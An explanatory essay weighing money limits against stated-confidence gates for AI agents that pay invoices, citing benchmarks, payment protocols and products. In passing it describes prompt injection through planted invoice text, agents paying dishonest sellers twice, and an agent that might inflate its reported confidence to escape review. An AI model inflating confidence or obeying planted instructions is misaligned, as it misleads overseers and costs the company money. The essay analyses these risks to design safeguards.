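# Should an AI agent's permissions depend on the money at stake, its stated confidence, or both?

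## What a permission rule for an AI agent decides

A permission rule for an AI agent determines which actions the agent may take by itself and which need a person's approval. Companies have begun to need such rules for financial tasks because AI agents now pay invoices, issue refunds and assess loan applications. The rule can depend on how much a mistake could cost, the agent's stated confidence, or both. Banks had the same problem with their staff long before AI, and they handled it largely by loan size. An employee may approve loans up to a set amount, and larger ones go to someone more senior.

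There is no consensus on what counts as an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that use agents. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. That definition is enough for questions of permission, because tools determine which actions a system can take. A language model that only writes text can recommend a payment, but it can't make one until it is connected to the company's bank account.

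### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order (the record of what the company agreed to buy and at what price), looks for an earlier payment of the same invoice, and sends the money. A clerk can check any payment before it goes out. Each check has a review cost of $5, which covers the clerk's time and the delay.

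Products close to this already exist. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes agents that extract data from invoices, match the invoices to purchase orders, make payments and request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in October 2026 in which agents pay invoices through suppliers' own web portals. The pilot covers only invoices that have already cleared the buyer's approval process, so the agent does not decide whether to pay them. The case is harder when the agent makes that decision too.

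In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The three best models each passed 79 tasks. Of all 960 runs, 175 failed, most commonly because the agent paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. When a seller requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. The purchases cost cents or less, and the researchers' company runs the gateway that the agents used, so the results are a poor guide to error rates on a $10,000 invoice. They do give a realistic picture of the kinds of errors agents make, and the models differed so much that it is hard to say how reliable AI agents are without naming the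 model.

The agent acts alone when it sends a payment that nobody has looked at first. An auditor may look at it next month, but by then the money has gone. Escalation means handing the decision to a person instead of acting on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a useful condition, which is that the agent suspends its work and resumes only when the answer comes back. An email to the clerk is not an escalation if the payment goes out anyway. (The same paper allows a more senior agent to give the answer. In the invoice setting it is always the clerk.)

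IMDA lists four levels of human oversight: a person approves every action; a person approves significant steps, such as any payment; a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount"; or a person only observes. A permission rule matters most at the third level, because someone has to decide what makes a payment critical.

Payments are also an unusual task for an agent. Anthropic sampled roughly a million tool calls and found that nearly half were for software engineering and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but IMDA lists payments as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data. The habits people form when delegating to coding agents may therefore not transfer well to agents that make payments.

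### Rules inside the model and outside it

Suppose the company wants the clerk to approve every payment above $500. It can write that into the agent's instructions, or it can set up the payment software to block any transfer above $500 until the clerk approves it. The written instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even when an invoice contains text planted to mislead it. The payment software applies the limit whatever the model does.

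IMDA recommends the software version, especially for riskier actions, and describes a company that enforces its limit in secure hardware. Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director declares a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the declared terms before it executes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the degree of autonomy as a setting in the "harness", the software around the model, that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. On that view, a company can raise its agent's limit from $50 to $5,000 without changing the model.

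Models also limit their own autonomy. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that the model can detect when a task is too hard for it, but weaker evidence, as Anthropic concedes, that it stops at the right moments.

A rule based on confidence depends on the model even when software outside the model enforces it. Payment software can enforce a minimum confidence as strictly as a $500 limit, but it reads the payment amount from the payment order and gets the confidence from the model. If the model reports 0.99 for every invoice, every invoice passes the confidence check.

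### Stake and confidence

The stake of an action is the most money the company can lose if that action is wrong. A $2,000 invoice has a stake of $2,000, because the whole sum could go to a fraudster who disappears. The stake is $2,000 even though most errors would cost less. For example, a supplier who overcharges by $100 costs the company $100, and an honest supplier will probably return a duplicate payment.

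A money limit lets the agent act alone only up to a set amount, per action or over a period. The invoice agent might have a limit of $500 per payment and $10,000 per week. Without the weekly limit, it could pay out $20,000 on its own in forty payments of $500.

Stated confidence is the probability a model reports that its answer or action is right. When proposing a payment, the agent might report a probability of 0.96 that the supplier is the right one, the amount matches the order and nobody has paid the bill before. A confidence gate lets the agent act alone only when its stated confidence is above a set level. If that level is 0.95, this payment goes out, but a payment with a stated confidence of 0.90 goes to the clerk.

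How well the gate works depends partly on calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If the agent states 0.95 on a set of payments and 95% of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 80% are correct, it is overconfident, and a manager who expected one error in twenty gets one in five. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicted real-world events had an even larger gap, as it was right 70% of the time when it stated 0.93.

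Good calibration is not enough to make a gate useful, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple case. Suppose the invoice agent is right on 95% of invoices and states 0.95 confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but a gate at 0.90 passes every invoice and a gate at 0.97 stops every invoice, so no threshold separates the bad invoices from the good. The agent would have to state lower confidence on the invoices it gets wrong. Researchers call this discrimination and measure it separately from calibration.

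A developer can get a confidence score by asking the model for one, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer, or by training a separate estimator to predict whether the answer is right. The estimator is often a small "probe" that takes the model's internal activations as input. Studies disagree about which method is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best method can depend on how the methods are measured, even for identical answers.

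### Two kinds of error

A permission rule can fail by letting the agent take a harmful action, such as paying a forged invoice unchecked, or by requiring a needless review, such as having the clerk spend $5 confirming a valid payment.

Raising the limit reduces needless reviews but lets more bad payments through. In an invented example, the company gets 1,000 invoices a month, and the agent would get 20 of them wrong. A $500 limit sends 300 invoices to the clerk, including 10 the agent would get wrong. The other 290 reviews are needless and cost $1,450, and 10 bad payments go out without review. A $2,000 limit sends only 80 invoices to the clerk, including 4 the agent would get wrong. Needless reviews drop to 76, at a cost of $380, but 16 bad payments go out.

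Because good and bad invoices come in all sizes, raising the limit to hold up fewer good ones also lets more bad ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. A confidence threshold has the same problem as long as the agent is more confident in some wrong payments than in some right ones. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs better information about which payments are wrong, and moving a threshold doesn't provide it.

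A working system shows the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that judges the coding agent's proposed actions in place of a human approver. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage that reconsidered only the flagged actions, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage can only release blocked actions, so it could not have reduced the share of dangerous actions missed. The size of the increase is less certain because the test set held only 52 dangerous actions, and 17% is about nine of them.

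The two errors rarely cost the same. A needless review costs $5 whatever the size of the invoice, so a single $12,000 payment to a fraudster costs as much as 2,400 needless reviews. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) argue that a system should lean towards the safer error when the other is much worse. Their example is hospital triage, where sending a critical patient to the waiting room is far worse than rushing a healthy one through.

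The $5 figure leaves out some of the costs of checking, so it doesn't show that the clerk should check nearly everything. Huang and Zhou also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "approve" by reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that overly frequent requests can lower the quality of review and use up the time that delegation was supposed to save. If so, needless reviews make the necessary ones worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the actions may have been fine. A check that costs $5 on a quiet morning also costs more when sixty other invoices are waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents compete for one person's attention, and the right moment for one agent to ask depends on what the others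 need.

### Three positions

A permission rule can depend on money alone, so that the agent pays any invoice up to $500 and sends the rest to the clerk. It can instead depend on confidence alone, so that the agent pays an invoice of any size if its stated confidence meets a set threshold. A third kind of rule uses both, and its most developed version sends an invoice to the clerk when the probability of error times the amount at stake exceeds the cost of review.

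Some published rules combine money and confidence more crudely. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a spending limit. So if the agent is unsure about a $4 invoice, it goes to the clerk, whose review costs $5. Worse, the guide counts purchases as irreversible, so its rule, applied literally, escalates every payment regardless of the threshold or the spending limit.

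The positions disagree mostly about facts. If stated confidence is accurate, a company that ignores it wastes a lot of the clerk's time. If it is inaccurate, a gate based on it gives the agent the most freedom where the agent is wrongly sure of itself. Buying a better model may not make stated confidence reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

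Confidence figures that were accurate when tested may also become less accurate once a permission rule depends on them. The supplier writes the amount on the invoice, but the agent produces the confidence figure that determines whether anyone checks its work. An agent whose training rewards finished payments could learn to report higher confidence. People whose authority stops at a set limit have similar reasons to distort what they report.

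All these rules also rely on the clerk. If the clerk approves every invoice, a $500 limit adds a $5 charge and a delay to each large invoice without protecting the company. A money limit also assumes that the sum on the invoice is a fair measure of the harm. It often is, but a $40 payment to a firm under sanctions can cost a company far more than $40, and wrongly refusing someone a loan harms the applicant without appearing as a loss in the bank's books.

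## The case for limits set in money

The main argument for a money limit is that it protects the company even when nobody knows how reliable the agent is. The amount is on the payment order before any money moves, so software outside the model can enforce the limit without relying on anything the agent reports about itself. If the agent misreads every invoice for a day, or follows instructions that a fraudster planted in one, the company still loses no more than the limit allows.

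Much of the new payment software for agents rests on this argument. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases that agents make on a person's behalf. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which planted text takes control of a model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, but limits on the amount and the payee keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the aim as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". A confidence gate doesn't give this protection, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the confidence it reports.

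### The most an agent can lose

If an agent may pay up to $50 at a time and has no other limit, it can lose $50,000 over 1,000 payments. The $50 limit alone therefore doesn't cap the company's total loss. Adding a limit of $1,000 a day stops the agent after 20 payments of $50, so it can't lose more than $1,000 that day, however many payments it gets wrong.

More generally, suppose the agent can make at most n payments in a period, each of at most L, with a limit of C on the total, from an account that holds B. The most it can lose in that period is the smallest of three amounts:

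min(n × L, C, B)

The error rate does not appear in the formula. The company can work out its maximum loss without testing the model, and the figure stays the same if it switches to another model. (The formula counts only the money paid out, and some harms have no price.)

The average loss does depend on the error rate. The table shows the average loss for an agent that tries to make 1,000 payments of $50 in one day, assuming each wrong payment loses the full $50.

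| Limits in force | Payments made | Average loss, 2% wrong | Average loss, 20% wrong | Loss, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | 1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $50 per payment, $1,000 per day | 20 | $20 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $50 per payment, $1,000 per day, $400 in the account | 8 | $8 | $80 | $400 |

A daily limit caps the loss for one day, but the total loss also depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If the company takes 30 days to discover the fault, a $1,000 daily limit allows up to $30,000 of wrong payments. If there is also a $5,000 monthly limit, a fault that lasts the whole calendar month costs at most $5,000. Circle, a digital-currency company, requires customers who set a general limit on an agent's wallet to set four limits: per transaction, per day, per week and per month, each at least as large as the one before.

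### Kinds of limit

A per-action limit is the simplest to enforce, because the software needs to check only the current payment. A cumulative limit caps the total over a period, and a rate limit caps the number of payments over a period. Both require a record of earlier payments. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, also distinguishes limits on a single transaction from "stateful" policies that depend on history.

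AP2's *Payment Mandate* shows how such checks work. A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. To apply a budget of $1,000, the software adds the new payment to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate and allows it only if the total is $1,000 or less. The mandate can also set how often the agent may pay, for example once a month and at most 12 times. This rate limit helps prevent duplicate payments, such as paying a monthly subscription twice in one afternoon. Duplicate payments were one of the most common failures that Chen and colleagues found in their tests of payment agents.

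A list of approved payees restricts where the money can go. It doesn't change the formula, but it makes a total loss less likely in the worst case, because it is easier to recover money from a regular supplier than from a stranger.

A fixed balance is also a limit, because an agent can't spend money that isn't in its account. Fireblocks, which holds digital currency for businesses, calls the balance "a hard ceiling" and recommends keeping it small and refilling it on a schedule. The ceiling holds even if someone makes a mistake in the other rules, but it depends on how the account is refilled. Adding $1,000 every Monday works roughly like a weekly limit, while refilling the account whenever it runs low removes the ceiling.

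A cumulative limit is only as reliable as the software that keeps the total. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*, a paper from the identity company ChainIT, that two requests can get past a limit if they arrive together and both read the same remaining balance. They propose reserving the money before authorising either payment. Cards can also go over their limits. According to *Issuing spending controls*, by the payment company Stripe, its running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, and merchants can add tips or fees later that push spending over the limit. Dakota, another payment provider, says its customers used to have to cancel an agent's mandate and create a new one to change a limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Now past spending still counts, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left if the customer raises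 the limit to $20,000.

Because of these flaws, a company shouldn't treat the formula as exact for every provider. But they are ordinary software problems that engineers can find by reading the code and fix for good, whereas nobody can inspect a model's stated confidence that way.

### When a person has to approve

Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* documents software that lets an agent pay for data and services on the web. The agent can't sign payments itself, so it sends each one to Fireblocks, which checks it against rules set by the company using the agent: a maximum per transaction (the guide suggests about a dollar), an hourly or daily maximum, and a list of permitted recipients. The company can also name a person who must approve any transaction above a set amount. Fireblocks sends the request to that person's phone and signs only after they approve. Because Fireblocks enforces the rules outside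 the agent's code, an attacker who takes over the agent's machine still can't get around them. Fireblocks also recommends requiring a second person's approval for any change to the rules.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes of approval. When the user is present, they approve each final purchase, whatever it costs. When the user is absent, the agent buys on its own within constraints the user approved in advance. In one example from the documentation, the user authorises up to $200 at one named merchant for one hour, and the agent spends $199. Conventional software, with no language model involved, checks the payment against the constraints. A payment of $201 would fail with an error message, and the agent would need a new authorisation from the user to go ahead.

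AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also lets a merchant require the user's confirmation if the merchant is unsure it can supply what the user wants. This trigger depends on the merchant's uncertainty, not on money or the agent's confidence. It is less clear how much the design has been used in practice. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 as of early 2026.

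Cards are the most familiar form of money limit, and PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the companies that now issue them to agents. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a card with a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can fetch the card number and buy things within that limit without asking anyone, but only a person can create the card, raise its limit or unfreeze it.

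Card payments leave little time for any check beyond a spending limit. With Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a company's software receives a request from Stripe to approve or decline each purchase. By default, it has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's standard rules. That is too little time for a person to review the purchase. Stripe suggests declining a suspicious purchase and flagging it to the agent or a human reviewer, so any human review comes after the refusal and the agent may have to try again.

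### Limiting the number of payments instead

A cumulative money limit has to be large enough for legitimate spending. If the company properly pays $40,000 on a busy day, a $1,000 daily limit would block legitimate payments, and a $40,000 limit would allow a $40,000 loss. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this matters for one type of payment batch, and whether a limit on the number of payments works better.

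In the study's example, a company has four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each payment, it has approved the original recipient and one alternative, and it allows at most one payment to switch to its alternative. Later it decides that the 12-unit payment should switch, but the payments are due before the payment software can verify that decision. The study assumes the worst case, in which an attacker completely controls the agent. The attacker can't forge or alter a payment, but can submit any of the eight approved versions, each at most once.

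Suppose the company limits the total that may go to alternative recipients. The limit must be at least 12 units, because the largest payment might be the one that needs to switch. If it is, the attacker can misdirect the whole batch of 24 units by sending the 12-unit payment to its original recipient and all three 4-unit payments to their alternatives. Now suppose the company instead allows only one payment in the batch to go to an alternative recipient, whatever the amount. The attacker can still misdirect the 12-unit payment but only one of the 4-unit payments, so the company loses 16 units.

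No rule with the same information can guarantee that fewer than 16 units go to the wrong recipients. Switching only the second payment is one of the plans the company approved, so the software has to allow it. If the company wanted the first payment to switch, that plan sends 12 + 4 = 16 units to the wrong recipients, and the software cannot detect the error.

The general result covers n payments of which at most q may switch. If each payment keeps the same amount when it switches, the count limit holds the worst-case loss to the sum of the 2q largest payments (or the whole batch, if there are fewer than 2q). That is the lowest loss any rule can achieve while still completing every approved plan on time. The tightest single money limit allows the sum of the q largest payments, plus the largest combination of the remaining payments that fits under the same sum. When n is greater than 2q, the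 count limit can reduce the worst-case loss by at most this fraction:

(n − 2q) / (2(n − q))

When a quarter of the payments may switch, this comes to one third, and the four-payment example reaches it exactly.

The reductions on larger sets of amounts were smaller. Zheng and colleagues divided 356,613 transaction amounts from an IBM simulator into batches. With batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could switch, the count limit reduced the total worst-case loss by about 16% to 17%. On 1,980 amounts from a set of test scenarios, the reduction was 10% to 13%. It fell to 2.7% when they kept the scenarios' original payment sequences, and the count limit made no difference when half or more of the payments could switch. They also tested both limits in existing delegation software from MetaMask, a digital wallet, with eight payments and two permitted switches. All 37 legitimate plans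 could be completed under both limits, and the count limit reduced the worst wrong payment total from 93,962 to 81,056 units of test currency.

The 16% figure probably overstates the method's benefit. The researchers widened the range of batch sizes and permitted switches after earlier results had shown small gains, and they constructed the recipients and the switches themselves. The proof doesn't depend on those choices, but it requires a trusted record of which payments the company approved. It also covers only the comparison of one money limit with one count limit. A company could match the count limit with many overlapping money limits, or set the count by hand.

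The study supports fixed limits in money over permissions based on confidence, since neither version of the limit needs any information from the agent about its own reliability. It also shows that a limit is a poor substitute for a check when every payment can wait until the software verifies the company's decision, because the worst-case loss in the model is then zero.

### Objections to money limits

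The most common complaint about money limits is that they stop safe large payments and let careless small ones through. Under a $500 limit, a company has to approve the same $9,000 rent payment to its landlord every month, while a $480 invoice from a supplier nobody recognises goes through without approval. Payee rules can fix part of this. The company can set a $10,000 limit for the landlord's account, keep $500 for everyone else, and require approval for any new payee. The system that Blackburn and colleagues describe requires human approval for a new payee, a changed destination or a higher value. The software can check all of these facts without relying on the model's judgement.

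Payee rules don't remove the cost of stopping good payments. In the example with 1,000 payments of $50, the daily limit holds back 980 of them. Having a clerk check them all at $5 each would cost $4,900. At a 2% error rate, those payments would have lost $980 on average without the checks, so on an ordinary day the company spends far more on checking than it saves. On a day when the agent gets everything wrong, the same checks could save $49,000. A money limit is therefore a form of insurance, and whether it is worth the price depends on how likely such a day is, which has to be estimated separately because the limit doesn't measure it.

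Another weakness is that one purchase can become several payments. A $900 order might arrive as two $450 invoices, each under a $500 limit, perhaps only because the supplier bills in instalments. A weekly limit of $10,000 still caps the total, but the clerk never sees a purchase that the company wanted a person to approve. A weekly limit per supplier would catch it, but would also delay suppliers who fill many small, legitimate orders. Requiring approval for the purchase rather than the payment is often better. AP2 does something similar by tying each payment to a particular checkout, and a company can do it by having the clerk approve the purchase order. Neither method helps if the purchase is split into several orders, so cumulative limits are still needed.

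An agent can also stay within its limit and buy something it should not have bought. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) makes this point about company cards, and Zhang and colleagues list "misuse under valid authorization" among the unsolved problems of agent payments. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Narrower permissions help to some extent. Stripe, for example, lets a company restrict a travel agent's card to airlines and hotels. But if the agent books a hotel in the wrong city at a price within the limit, the payment still passes these checks.

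## The case for letting the agent's confidence decide

An invoice's amount is weak evidence of whether it is correct, so a money limit can block a routine rent payment and allow a doubtful small bill. Payee rules help, but many signs of a bad invoice are hard to write down in advance. The description might not fit what the supplier normally sells, or the bill might cover work that the company cancelled a week earlier. An agent that reads the documents can consider these signs when it states its confidence, and a confidence gate uses that confidence to decide whether the agent may pay.

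Small errors also add up. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices a month, a $500 limit lets ten wrong payments go out unreviewed each month. If they average $300 and the company recovers none of the money, it loses $36,000 a year. Supporters of a confidence gate would rather have the clerk check invoices on which the agent reports low confidence, whatever their size.

### Ranking payments by confidence

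The theory behind this is selective prediction, in which a system acts on some cases and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on how to trade errors against the cost of rejecting a case. Two numbers describe such a system. Coverage is the share of cases on which it acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the agent handles C cases correctly and E wrongly out of N, then, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

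Coverage = (C + E) / N

Risk = E / (C + E)

To see how the error rate changes with coverage, a company takes past invoices whose correct outcome it knows and sorts them by the agent's confidence, highest first. It then calculates the error rate for the top half, the top 80%, and so on. Plotting error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The table shows error rate and coverage for an invented set of 1,000 invoices, 20 of which the agent gets wrong.

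| Stated confidence | Invoices | Wrong | Actually right | Coverage if the agent pays this group and those above | Error rate among those payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 1 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.98 | 300 | 2 | 99.3% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.97 | 100 | 2 | 98.0% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.96 | 60 | 5 | 91.7% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 75.0% | 100% | 2.0% |

If the agent pays the 90% of invoices it is most confident about on its own, the clerk checks the other 100, 15 of which are wrong, at a cost of $500. Under the $500 money limit, the clerk had to check 300 invoices to reach ten wrong ones. The comparison favors the confidence gate, because the table assumes that the agent's doubts fall on the right invoices. It also counts errors instead of dollars, and a money limit stops the largest errors.

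The agent in the table is badly calibrated. It states 0.95 for invoices it gets right only 75% of the time, but this doesn't matter for choosing which invoices to check. If the agent had stated 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55 for the five groups, the order would be the same and the clerk would get the same 100 invoices. According to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), performance depends only on how well the score ranks cases by likely correctness.

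The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy matters a great deal when estimating the risk of a single payment. A stated confidence of 0.95 on an $80 invoice implies a 5% chance of losing $80, an average loss of $4, so a $5 check seems not worth paying for. But the agent gets 25% of invoices at that confidence wrong, so the average loss is $20. Stated confidence can also be too low. A $1,000 invoice at 0.99 appears to carry an average loss of $10, which would justify the check, but the agent gets only one in 500 of these wrong, so the average loss is $2. The company could use its own records to correct the stated confidence, treating 0.95 as 0.75, for as long as the agent and the invoices stay much the same.

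Tests on real models show how much depends on how well a confidence signal ranks answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two signals for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a set of school science questions. The first was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the second came from asking the same model to verify the answer. When the model answered the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its error rate was 36.9% with the first signal and 27.1% with the second. To keep errors at 10%, it could answer only 0.9% of the questions with the first signal, but 46.3% with the second. On a test built around common misconceptions, verification helped less, and a different probability score beat it. These error rates are far too high for payments, but a company would probably still need to test any confidence signal on its own task.

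It also needs enough test cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates when the system has accepted fewer than 50 cases. Payments need many more because errors are rare. In the table's top group of 500 invoices, one more mistake would double the error rate.

### Ramp's expense agent

Ramp, which issues cards to agents, also sells an agent that reviews employees' expenses. The agent checks the receipt, the merchant and the stated purpose against the customer's written expense policy. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* (2025) reports that the agent fully handles more than 65% of approvals at Ramp itself.

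Ramp decided against numerical confidence scores because it found that models almost always gave a figure of 70% to 80%. If a model gives every expense the same score, such as 75%, the scores can't be used to rank its decisions by how likely they are to be correct. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every expense 75% gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

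The agent instead approves expenses that clearly fit the policy, rejects those that clearly conflict with it, and marks the rest "needs review". It sends that last group to whoever would have handled them before, with an explanation of why it was unsure.

This is a confidence gate that uses three categories instead of a numerical score. With a numerical score, a company can choose any point on the risk-coverage curve by moving the threshold, but three categories give it only one. That also makes the approach harder to compare with others, since a system can look more accurate just by acting less often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing methods at the same coverage.

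Ramp's customers can adjust the agent's freedom in other ways. The settings range from having a person review every expense above $50 to having a person review only what the agent finds suspect, which Ramp says it often does itself. Customers can also add dollar limits and lists of blocked vendors. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* gives the example of automatic approval only below $1,000. According to ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a talk by the company, customers who first asked for automatic approval wanted it for small sums, such as anything under $20. Ramp shows that a company can use an agent's doubts to decide what a person reviews, but many of its customers probably rely on money limits as well.

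The agent has since become more widely used. Ramp's later analysis, *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI*, reports that it handles more than a million expenses a month and approves three out of four in-policy expenses without a person seeing them. It sends about twice as many expenses to a person when a customer's policy is vague. Among customers who have used the agent for at least six months, the share of expenses it marks as unsure fell by roughly 60% between the first month and the sixth. Ramp credits clearer policies, which customers rewrite partly in response to the agent's suggestions. That is plausible, but the drop is an improvement only if the additional decisions are correct, and the analysis gives no error rate.

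The agent often catches errors that a money limit would miss. Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* mentions personal Amazon purchases mixed into a business order, and subscriptions to the dating app Hinge on a card meant for software.

All these figures come from the company that sells the product. The original 65% is a coverage figure, reported without the selective risk. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* gives both, with about 85% fewer manual reviews and accuracy above 99% for early customers, but doesn't explain how Ramp measured accuracy. The choice of measure matters because, as Ramp found, finance teams often approve reasonable expenses that break the policy. Ramp therefore had its own staff label test cases instead of treating the customer's decision as correct. Mistakes with expenses are also relatively easy to correct. A company card purchase has usually happened before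 the review, and a reviewer who spots a mistake can ask the employee to repay the money, whereas a fraudulent supplier is unlikely to return a payment.

### Why models guess

Ramp gave its models the option to answer "I'm not sure" because, in its experience, forcing them to decide leads to invented answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models guess even when they have that option. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

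Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and admitting ignorance has no chance, so guessing always has the better expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. A developer who optimises a model for such benchmarks therefore rewards it for guessing. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will rank higher than the one that admits it is unsure.

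The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only that guessing is the best strategy under this grading. The paper doesn't test how much of the guessing in real models comes from the grading.

Their remedy is to put a penalty for errors in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

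p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have worked similarly.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same scoring on a different scale, with 1 − t points for a right answer and a loss of t for a wrong one. The average score per question is then

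Coverage × (1 − Risk − t)

The penalty can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong, while a more cautious model answers 60% and gets 1% of those wrong. With no penalty (t = 0), the first scores 0.76 and the second 0.59. At t = 0.9, the first scores 0.040 and the second 0.054.

Other researchers had proposed penalties, but Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination. One model can do well at every threshold if the threshold is stated. If it is hidden, the model has to use a single level of caution, which will be too high for some tests and too low for others.

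A company could apply the same idea to permissions by telling the agent how sure it must be before paying, then checking the error rate at several thresholds. The agent would not have to report a number, which avoids the problem Ramp found with numerical scores. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. Like any limit written only in the agent's instructions, the threshold would work only if the model followed it.

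### Handing over partway through a task

A confidence gate normally acts once, when the agent has finished its work and proposes a payment. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can stop earlier. As the agent works, the software keeps estimating the probability that the finished answer will be right, and it hands the task to a stronger model if that estimate falls too low. The same reasoning would apply to handing the task to a person.

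Shaikh fits the estimate to past runs with known outcomes rather than asking the model how confident it is. The fit uses signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the Bayesian part of the method, each new signal raises or lowers the estimate.

Suppose that at some point the estimate is b. Finishing costs κ for each remaining step, plus an expected (1 − b) × L, where L is the cost of a wrong answer. Handing over costs a fixed γ, plus (1 − q) × L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right. With r steps left, handing over is cheaper than finishing when

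b < q − γ/L + rκ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and L is 1, so at the last step the agent should hand over if its estimate is below 0.75. Because L is the same for every task, this rule depends only on the agent's confidence.

However, an agent that applies the formula at every step hands tasks over too soon, because the formula compares handing over now with finishing the whole task and leaves out the option of continuing for a while to learn more. In the simulation, the agent handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Under a rule that allowed for the value of waiting, it handed over 40%, cost less and got 96.0% of the final answers right. That rule's threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step, then rose to 0.75.

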